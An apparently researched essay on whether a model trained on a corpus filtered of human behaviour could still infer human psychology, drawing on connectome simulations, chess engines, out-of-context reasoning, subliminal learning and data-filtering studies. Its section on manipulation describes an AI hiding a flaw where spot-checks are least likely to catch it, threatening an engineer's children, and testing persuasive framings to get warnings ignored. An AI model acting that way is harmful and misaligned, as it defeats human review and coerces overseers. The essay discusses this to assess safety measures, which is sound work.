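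Critics have since shown how easily such models can mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body and trained another network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton's team posted the paper two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes a neuroscientist who thinks any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might make it walk. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and said the model was not a full copy of a fly.

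Two later projects avoided the problem by comparing the real wiring with scrambled versions, without training either. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that many scrambled networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real one, so we can infer little about the wiring from the rhythm of walking. But the real network made opposing leg muscles alternate more strongly than any scrambled network did. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the real network scored 0.31, and the best of 40 scrambled versions scored about 0.15.

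Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues put a network of 172,433 neurons, wired from a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, into a simulated body and let it search for sources of odour (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). It reached 95% of them, against 18% for a scrambled network in which every neuron kept its number of connections. But only 7 of 15 known pathways passed all the tests. One failed because the real fly uses an electrical connection that the map omits. An odour activated 68% of the cells in a memory centre where 5 to 10% respond in a living fly, and the simulated body turned away from the side a real fly would turn towards. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" and not of the living brain.

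The fly results are good evidence that a dataset can reveal a lot of behaviour without describing any. They are weaker evidence about the primate corpus, which contains no map of a human brain. It does contain human genomes, and in principle a reasoner could use physics to work out how a brain grows from a genome. But a human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and a list of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, with 36 bits to identify the target of each, would take about 600,000 times as many. The genome therefore encodes rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its synapses, and chance and experience settle most of the details. Nobody can yet compute even the general layout of a brain from a genome, but a developer who relies on that is relying on a limit that future science could remove.

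### What depends on accident

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that evolution depended too much on accidents for anyone to deduce much about what it would produce. He wrote in 1989 that he doubted anything like humans would evolve again, even if the history of life were replayed a million times.

Richard Lenski began something close to this experiment in February 1988, when he started 12 identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, people in his laboratory move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The liquid contains citrate, which these bacteria normally can't use when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 15 years. None of the other 11 had evolved it after more than 65,000 generations (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism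 in evolution*). When the researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples, they found that the new ability depended on particular earlier mutations.

Minnich and Hovde dispute this reading in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). They grew a different strain with citrate as its only source of carbon, and it evolved the ability within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's strain was missing five DNA letters in a row, which disabled a gene that the bacteria need to get the full benefit from citrate. Lenski and others reply that experiments under such different conditions are irrelevant to what happened in his flasks.

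The two sides are closer than they sound on the question of what a model could derive. Five letters missing from the strain's genome made a difference of many years. No general principle could have revealed that they were missing, but someone reading the genome could have seen it at once. Similarly, an accident that happened to human ancestors can't be deduced from the theory of evolution alone, but if it left a trace in human bodies, a model trained on papers about those bodies may not need to deduce it.

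Evolution is also less erratic than Gould expected. Blount and colleagues conclude that it often repeats itself in closely related lineages and diverges more when the lineages are more different. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, adds that even distant species have often evolved similar traits through changes in the same genes. Because closely related species often evolve in similar ways, other primates are a good guide to people, so a corpus about primates is a poor choice for a developer who wants to exclude psychology.

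Culture produces accidental features of human psychology that leave no trace in the body. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Anthropologists who ran the game in 15 small-scale societies found average offers of about a quarter in some and more than half in others. Genetics and physiology would not predict which society makes which offer. Because these societies share nearly all of their biology, comparing them also helps to identify what biology leaves open.

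### Choosing premises with hindsight

The scientists who derived facts about minds all had long experience of people, which may have helped them choose their premises. Hamilton's rule can predict either devotion to a newborn or abandonment, depending on the values of *b* and *c*. A writer who knows that most parents love their children will pick values that predict devotion, and probably won't try others.

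This help has a rough upper limit, as does the help from a developer's choice of hyperparameters. If a scientist uses knowledge of people to choose among 16 equally plausible sets of premises, the choice adds at most 4 bits. Without those bits, a model would have to spread probability across the conclusions of all 16 sets.

The cases differ in how well they stand up to this objection. Anderson and Schooler knew the century-old forgetting curve before they looked at any headlines. Their measurements could still have failed to match it, but they might then have tried a different record or theory. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their network to detect motion because decades of experiments had shown that this part of the fly's brain does so. The prediction about taste neurons from Shiu's model is a stronger case because it contradicted what other researchers believed and was made before the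 experiment.

Alexander's prediction holds up best, because its target was unknown. *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat* (Gadagkar, 2021) describes him as an expert on crickets who was also much concerned with what Darwinism meant for human affairs. His ideas about parents and offspring may therefore have come partly from human families. But human families don't have sterile workers, and knowing about them would not have led him to predict hard clay and tubers.

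The objection is also weaker against a model with data on many species. The model could check which premises correctly predict the behaviour of macaques, baboons and gibbons, then use those premises to predict human behaviour without any data on people. A developer could test how well this works by removing everything about gibbon behaviour from the corpus and asking the trained model to predict it. Chess allows a similar test on people, since a program can learn the game without human data and then try to predict human moves.

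### Which facts manipulation needs

These cases suggest a way to sort psychological facts by what a model must have in order to derive them.

Some facts about human psychology can be inferred from general principles with very little data. Any animal whose young are helpless and take a lot of effort to raise probably has strong motives to protect them, any mind with limited time takes shortcuts, and any memory with limited capacity will tend to keep what was recent or frequent. A developer would have to remove most of biology from the training data to remove these facts.

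Other facts depend on human biology, and a model could derive some of them from papers on the body. Human eyes have three types of colour-sensitive cell, which respond most strongly to light of about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. From their full response curves, a model could calculate that a mixture of red and green light looks the same to people as pure yellow light. This fact about human experience follows from physics and a few genes. The strength of anchoring and the speed of forgetting probably also depend on human biology, but nobody knows how to calculate either from the body.

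The rest depends on history and individual lives. It includes what nodding means, which languages people speak, how much they offer in the ultimatum game and what a particular engineer is afraid of. The argument from two humanities applies fully to these facts. If the training data would have been the same whether or not one of them was true, a model can't infer it, however much it reasons.

Manipulation can draw on all of these, but its crudest forms need the least. Suppose an AI system submits a design with 400 components and the engineers have time to check 20 of them at random. If one component is flawed, they will miss it 95% of the time. The system could improve those odds just by putting the flaw in the component that takes longest to check. To do this, it would need to know that checkers have limited time, which is true of any checker, including another machine. Threatening someone's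 children also takes little knowledge of people beyond what follows from the earlier argument about the brain's energy needs. The system would also need a language to make the threat in, which it could learn from a corpus of scientific papers.

Persuading a particular engineer to ignore a warning is different, because it helps to know whom she trusts, what she wants from her career and how people in her company admit to mistakes. Restricting the training data can keep this from a model at first, but the engineer may reveal much of it once she starts working with the system. Even without these details, a system that could send many messages and see the responses could learn what works by trial and error. If one way of presenting a design won approval 70% of the time and another 50%, about a hundred trials of each would usually be enough to tell them apart.

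## Chess as a measured case of predicting people without human data

Chess programs can learn the game without seeing a person play. People have played more than a billion recorded games on one website, so researchers can check how many human moves such a program predicts. No comparable test exists for the rest of human behaviour.

### A player that never saw a human game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. At first these numbers are random. To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and picks among the moves the simulations favour. Training then adjusts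 the network so that its probabilities come closer to the simulations' choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. As the network improves, so do the simulations, which produce better games to learn from.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and lost none.

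Its developers gave it very little chess knowledge beyond the rules. They matched the network to the grid of the board, scaled one setting to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long games drawn. The training games contain no documents about people, so any practical leakage score would be zero. As with self-play in Go, the only information about people comes from the rules and settings that people chose.

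### Human concepts without human teachers

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They defined a concept as anything a programmer can calculate from a position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many of their concepts came from the evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, and they wrote 116 more.

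To test for a concept, the researchers showed the trained network about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 values in each of its 20 layers. They tried to predict the concept from a weighted sum of a small number of those values. If the sum also predicted the concept in new positions, that layer contained it in an easily readable form. They repeated this at many stages of training. They also fitted the same kind of sum to the raw board, to see what the network had added. Finally, they fitted it to random numbers, to check that the method wouldn't find a concept in arbitrary data.

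Many concepts passed the test. After 64,000 training steps, the network's values from the tenth layer onwards predicted more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. They also accurately predicted threats of checkmate and chances to capture the queen. They were less accurate for pawns, and barely predicted how many pawns stood on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be at fault, since pawns are spread over the board and the sum could use only a few values.

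"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used the difference in pieces to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result. During training, the implied value of each piece settled close to the value that beginners learn. AlphaZero first learned that having more pieces matters, and later learned about king safety and mobility. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, noticed a similar order in samples of AlphaZero's games before he saw these measurements.

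The concepts are facts about chess, and people and AlphaZero probably share them because the concepts help both to win. A developer who finds a human concept inside a model therefore can't conclude that the model learned it from people. The method also can't show whether AlphaZero uses a concept, only that the concept can be predicted from information in AlphaZero's network.

### The same openings in a different order

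Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself. Its first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. White has 20 possible first moves, so an untrained network that gives each the same probability has an uncertainty of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. In three training runs, McGrath and colleagues saw this fall to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits. In the 135 recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players was 1.87 bits.

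The Ruy Lopez, a centuries-old opening, is a clearer example of a choice that the rules don't settle. After White's third move, Black can bring out a second knight (the Berlin defence) or advance a pawn on the edge of the board. Chess theorists rate the two moves about equally. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random numbers. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%.

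People long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Kramnik made it fashionable. Because its popularity depends on history, AlphaZero could not have predicted it from the rules, although the value of a queen does follow from the general principles of the game. Similarly, a model can't predict from primate physiology whether people nod to say yes.

### How often engines predict human moves

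In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how well good play predicts the moves people make. They used games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is about 1525 and about 10% of players are above 2000. They made nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They removed each side's first five moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions per set. A program scored a point each time it chose the move the person had played.

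"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" tested Stockfish at different search depths and eight versions of Leela, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learns from self-play. The paper also introduced Maia, a family of nine networks similar to Leela's. Each Maia network learned from 12 million human games in one rating band and predicted the next human move without searching ahead.

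| Program | Highest share of human moves matched | Rating band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, barely trained | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, partly trained | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

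Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, by about five percentage points at depth 15. Leela's results hardly depended on the players' ratings, and the partly trained version in the table matched about 40% of moves at 1100, 1500 and 1900. Each Maia network did best near the ratings it was trained on. The one trained on 1900-rated players matched only 46% of 1100-rated players' moves, but that was as good as any result for Leela or Stockfish.

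Leela is the fairer test of what can be predicted without human data, because human experts wrote Stockfish's evaluation rules. Even with that help, Stockfish gained only two points from searching 15 levels deep instead of one. A stronger engine does not necessarily play more like a person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found patterns in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human games.

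Weakening the engines doesn't make them play more like people either. The partly trained Leela was worse than the strongest version at predicting the moves of players at nearly every level, so its mistakes were evidently not the ones people make.

### Better predictions from more human data

Later programs have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that adjusts to a player's rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games, treating the moves like words in a text. The best overall result so far comes from Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested on the same 884,049 positions as its predecessors:

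| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

OpenAI did not design the language model GPT-3.5 for chess, but the model probably learned to predict human moves from game records in its training text. This shows how easily a general collection of documents can teach a model about behaviour that nobody meant to include.

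Recent moves also help predict a player's next move. Monroe and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small version of Maia-3 from 54.0% to 55.4% by giving it the previous seven positions as well as the current one. The gain was largest for weak players, probably because their earlier moves reveal something about how they play. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.23% accuracy on its own test positions for a model given the move history and the time, and 47.61% for a version given only the position.

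Accuracy is higher for the very best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) combined a smaller version of Maia-3 with Stockfish's calculations. For players rated above 3000, the combination and a short description of each player's style raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.4%. Below 2800, the combination made almost no difference. Carlson first had to remove the accounts of computer programs and suspected cheats, which supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000. Without that step, the test would mostly have measured how well one engine predicts another, even though the data was labelled "human games".

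### What the difference measures

Leela's best result was 46%, and Maia-3 reached 57.1%. The two were tested on different positions, but the original Maia scored about 52% on both sets, so a rough comparison is reasonable. Self-play alone gives about four fifths of the accuracy that a model can get from human games.

This comparison understates the gap between self-play and training on human games, because many moves in chess are forced or obvious. After a capture, for example, the only sensible reply is often to recapture. The barely trained Leela matched 26.3% of the moves of 1100-rated players, which gives a rough idea of how many moves are this easy. Suppose 26.3% of positions are so easy that every program gets them right. Leela would then be right in 27% of the remaining positions (19.7 out of 73.7) and Maia-3 in 42% (30.8 out of 73.7). On these harder moves, self-play would be a little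 under two thirds as accurate as training on human games.

The correction is only approximate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia's lead over Leela was about the same whether one move was much better than the others or several were equally good. Records of human games therefore also help predict moves in positions that look easy, perhaps because people sometimes miss the obvious move.

Maia-3 could not have learned to predict all of the 43% of moves it gets wrong. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so no model could come close to 100%. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players. Some of the remaining errors depend on the individual player. Carlson cites earlier work that gained another four to five percentage points by training on a single player's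 games, but this took at least 5,000 games. In Carlson's own system, a description of a new player's style starts to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or two games, though only slightly at first.

The 11-point gap between Leela and Maia-3 also doesn't prove that a model needs human records to predict those moves. Leela was designed to choose the best move, not to predict what a person would play. A stronger reasoner might use the fact that its opponent has three minutes and can consider only a few moves to work out which good moves that player would overlook. Leela's 46% is therefore a minimum for what can be predicted without human games, and nobody knows how much higher such a reasoner could get.

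Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident a program is, but an estimate in bits would. In Carlson's tests, encoding each human move with the smaller Maia-3 took about 1.64 bits on average, compared with 4.32 bits for choosing at random among 20 legal moves. Measuring a self-play program the same way, after adjusting it to give its best estimate of human moves, would show how many bits per move the human games had added.

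### Mistakes and habits

Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that knows which mistakes its overseers tend to make. Chess offers some evidence on how well a model can learn this from records. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network on 182 million human blunders and 272 million other moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network used the position, the players' ratings and the time left to predict whether the next move would be a blunder. Its accuracy was 71.7% on a test where guessing would get 50%, and 67.7% when it used only the position.

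Allie also learned when people resign and how long they think about a move. There is no reason to expect a model trained by self-play to learn these habits. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every training move, however easy. McGrath and colleagues had it resign most hopeless games when its expected score fell to 5%, a threshold chosen by people.

### Why the figures don't carry over to ordinary life

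Leela can predict many human moves because both players are trying to win under the same fixed rules, so a good move is always a reasonable guess. It would do much worse at predicting a parent who was trying to lose to a child without being noticed. The test also made prediction much easier by giving Leela the exact position a person faced, with only about 20 or 30 possible moves.

A scientific corpus supplies no such rules or goals for human life. It may record how much energy a brain uses, but a model would still have to work out what people are trying to achieve, what choices they think they have and what situations they are likely to be in. An engineer reviewing a design may want it to be safe, but she may also want to finish by Friday or avoid an argument with her manager, and the model couldn't learn from physiology papers which mattered most to her. But a model trained on the primate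 corpus would have information about human bodies and related species, which AlphaZero lacked. The chess results therefore can't show whether such a model would predict more or less than four fifths of what it could learn from human records.

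## Whether models recover facts that were removed from their training data

A developer who deletes every document about people from a scientific corpus still leaves hints about people in the remaining documents, such as p-values and growth curves, but a model might never combine them. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models combine such hints, and their results seem at first to conflict. Some models worked out facts that no training document stated, while others, trained on filtered data, knew almost nothing about the missing subject.

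### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small new dataset. Each statement in the dataset gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place identified only by a number, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The numbered places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added random errors to the distances.

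The distance between Sydney and City 50337 (Paris) only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city usually narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance determines which one is correct.

After training on 5,045 statements about each place, GPT-3.5 named the place correctly 56% of the time on average. The question included none of the distances from those statements, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It also gave 57% probability to the correct typical food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

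A search of this dataset for explicit content about Paris would have found nothing. But GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it needed the distances only to work out which city was called City 50337. Picking one city out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information. Everything else the model could output about City 50337 came from its background knowledge.

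The researchers also set four more abstract tasks:

| Task | What the training data showed | What GPT-3.5 had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How often each coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but its answers distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 trained models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The definition of each function | Correct for most simple functions |
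| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value, on average |

The parity task resembles the XOR example, in which no single document reveals anything about the hidden value. Suppose *X*₂ + *X*₃ is even and *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ is odd. Then *X*₁ must be 1, although neither sum alone reveals it. If *X*₁ + *X*₂ is also odd, *X*₂ and *X*₃ must both be 0. Scoring documents one at a time would not detect that they jointly reveal these values, but GPT-3.5 mostly inferred such values correctly.

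When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to work out the hidden values in the cities, coins and parity tasks. The model trained on the documents therefore probably worked out those values during training, rather than by recalling the documents when asked.

Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so it was apparently better at using what it had learned. GPT-3.5 struggled to define functions that combine multiplication with addition, and it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one learned function to the output of another. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous in this way.

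### What newer models can do

No one appears to have published a rerun of the five tasks on the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. The evidence that the ability has improved comes from related tests. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the city experiment, lists many of these tests in a short guide to the field.

One of these tests concerned a psychological trait. The experimenters trained a model to choose risky options in financial decisions, using data that never mentioned risk. According to Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, the model then described itself as "risk-loving". It had identified and named the feature that its training examples shared. As with Paris, it had already learned the concept before this training.

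Other tests check whether a model can combine facts it learned separately. A question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to find the year, 1989, and then the winner, Camilo José Cela, without writing out the steps. Evans notes that GPT-3, which researchers used in the first such experiments in 2023, was much weaker at this than recent models. In tests in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models can combine two or even three facts in this way, which Evans calls a notable update on earlier work.

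Combining facts is much harder when all of them are new. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through fine-tuning could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. For example, a model that learned that an invented woman works for a real company might correctly name her employer's home country, but fail if the company was invented too. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a similar weakness with simple logic. Models that learned in training that *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c* were usually better than chance at comparing *a* with *c*, but weren't consistent.

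These tests are stricter than ordinary use because they stop the model from writing out its steps. A model that has learned two facts separately is much more likely to combine them if it can write both down before it answers. The tests therefore probably understate what a current model could work out about people from a filtered corpus.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

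1. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. No practical leakage score would find a cat in those lists.

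Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, the tendency to write a certain number is 2*a* + *b*, and the tendency to name cats is *a* + 3*b*. Someone turns this model into a teacher that names cats more often by raising *b* by 1, which raises the cat tendency by 3 and also raises the number tendency by 1.

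A student with the same weights is then trained to match the teacher's numbers. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the numbers, so *a* rises by 0.4 and *b* by 0.2, which raises the number tendency by the required 1. These changes also raise the cat tendency by 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, a third of the teacher's increase. In a different student, whose cat tendency is *a* − 3*b*, the same training would lower that tendency by 0.2.

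In a real network, the effect of changing a weight depends on all the other weights, so two models are sure to respond alike only if they start out the same. Let *v* be a small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let *J* be the table of how much each weight affects each output on the training text. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jv*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

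$$v^{\top}J^{\top}Jv = \lVert Jv\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first step may therefore bring it no closer to the teacher, but it can't move the student farther away. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Later experiments mostly confirm that a shared starting point matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

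*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison. It used Pythia, a family of small open models, and counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group. When teacher and student shared the same model, 97% of students met this standard, and the typical gain was about 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% met it, and the typical gain was less than one point.

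The effect is also fragile in some settings. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The student named wolves about 50% of the time when the test began with the standard instruction used in training, but only 13% of the time without it. Before training, it named wolves 9% of the time. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the add-on can't be the whole explanation.

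### What this means for synthetic science data

Suppose the developer of a science model uses an older model, which knows a great deal about people, to write a million chemistry problems. Subliminal learning would be strongest if the new model started from the older one's weights, but then it would already know about people, and no choice of chemistry problems could remove that knowledge. A new model that started from random weights would probably pick up little from numbers alone.

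Other kinds of synthetic data transfer more from the older model to the new one. Tang and colleagues review several experiments showing that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. A developer might also train the new model on the older model's probabilities for every possible next word, a common technique that teaches faster than finished text. When Tang and colleagues used this technique, a preference for bears passed from one model to a different one in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text never mentioned bears, but the first model gave the word "bear" some probability at every point, and the second model learned from those probabilities.

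Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had become very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. A student model built on the same base model was then trained on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27% to about 44%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

In all these cases the student already knew about cats, bears or letters. Tang and colleagues' tests with probabilities suggest that a student needs some knowledge before it can pick up a teacher's preference. Students that had completed only 2,000 of their 143,000 original training steps picked up almost none of the preference, even from strongly biased teachers, but by 4,000 steps they had begun to pick it up. The student's initial ignorance would therefore give little protection to a developer who used an older model's data throughout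 a long training run.

The safest synthetic data would come from ordinary simulation code, or from an older model trained only on filtered data. If the developer has to use a general model to generate the data, it would be better to start the new model from fresh weights and train it on the general model's text than on its output probabilities.

### Filters that kept a subject out

The best evidence that removal works comes from studies that filtered training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biological weapons and trained their models on 550 billion tokens. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure of knowledge, because picking the longest answer scored 46%. They also used a version that doesn't show the options together and instead scores the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. The filtered models scored about as well as chance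 on this version, and as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. But they still performed well when given a passage that contained the answer, so filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to understand them.

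In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology, which is closer to the problem of the primate corpus. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models they removed whole medical documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases.

The largest model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The largest model trained without medical words and phrases did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th. Both effects grew with the size of the model.

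Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary, so Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models medical exams. The filtered models did about as well as chance on two of the exams. The models trained without medical words and phrases did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects.

This is fairly strong evidence that small models don't recover medical knowledge from biology. The biology left in their training data includes cells, infection and inheritance, from which a good reasoner could work out a fair amount about disease. It is much weaker evidence about what a strong learner would do. A model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and it had little opportunity to derive anything because it answered the exam without lengthy reasoning.

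The factor of 7,000 compares a filtered model with unfiltered ones, and it grows with model size because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, so a larger filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one and still know more than a smaller filtered model.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse. Very capable models may learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. They note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents. About 11% of their own filter's labels disagreed with their reference labels, and adding even a small number of random errors made the filter much less effective.

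Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by training models to predict medical text badly while they learned everything else. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. A developer could try the same with psychology, but would need a large collection of psychological text for the training. That training would also expose the model to the text the developer wanted to keep from it.

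### Single facts and general patterns

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filters work for some subjects and not others. Their filters removed precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text had less success at making models safe. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because being toxic takes no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from many kinds of text.

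Experiments on smaller deletions, reviewed in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), fit this explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues removed or disguised the names in particular facts and retrained their models, which then had trouble learning those facts. However, Christoph and colleagues found that some models knew facts whose two halves never appeared together in the data, which they attributed to likely guesses and related facts. For example, a model might guess that a man with a Polish surname was born in Warsaw.

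Grammar seems harder to remove. Misra and Mahowald deleted every phrase like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural, and their models still learned to accept such phrases from related ones. Patil and colleagues got similar results for a range of grammatical rules. Oba and colleagues instead added invented words. Their models learned how to use a word from direct examples, such as the word followed by "loves herself", but not from sentences that gave the same evidence less directly. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore wonder whether the models that seemed to recover deleted grammar had learned the rules or only repeated common word combinations.

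Small models also learn so few facts that deleting one from their training data reveals little. A deletion is informative only if the model would otherwise have learned the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text and tested it on 7,731 facts, with about 32 possible answers for each. With nothing removed, it answered 3.6% correctly, which is close to guessing. Only 601 of the facts had both halves appear together more than ten times in the data.

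### When scattered hints are enough

In each successful case, one hidden quantity affected many training examples, learning it helped the model predict those examples, and the answer was something the model had already learned about. GPT-3.5 needed only about 10 bits of information to identify Paris, and it had 5,045 statements to get them from.

A medical exam, by contrast, covers thousands of separate facts, most of which leave few traces in text about other subjects. Working out the right dose of a drug would hardly help a model predict a page about photosynthesis, so training does little to encourage this, even if the text contains the necessary hints.

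Parts of the primate corpus resemble the city task. Researchers' wish to publish may affect the p-values in a large share of the papers, so a model would very likely learn to track that wish, as in the freezer example. It might not recognise the wish as ambition, but it could well learn that concept from papers on how macaques compete for rank.

Human beings are rather like City 50337 in that their genomes, growth rates and hormones place them at measurable distances from chimpanzees, macaques and gibbons, whose behaviour the papers describe. But GPT-3.5's training data included text about Paris under its real name, whereas the filtered corpus would contain nothing about human behaviour. A fairer test would remove Paris from a model's training data, keep Brussels, Lyon and London, and then ask about the unnamed city between them. The model would probably infer correctly that people there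 eat bread and cheese, but it couldn't infer the names of the streets.

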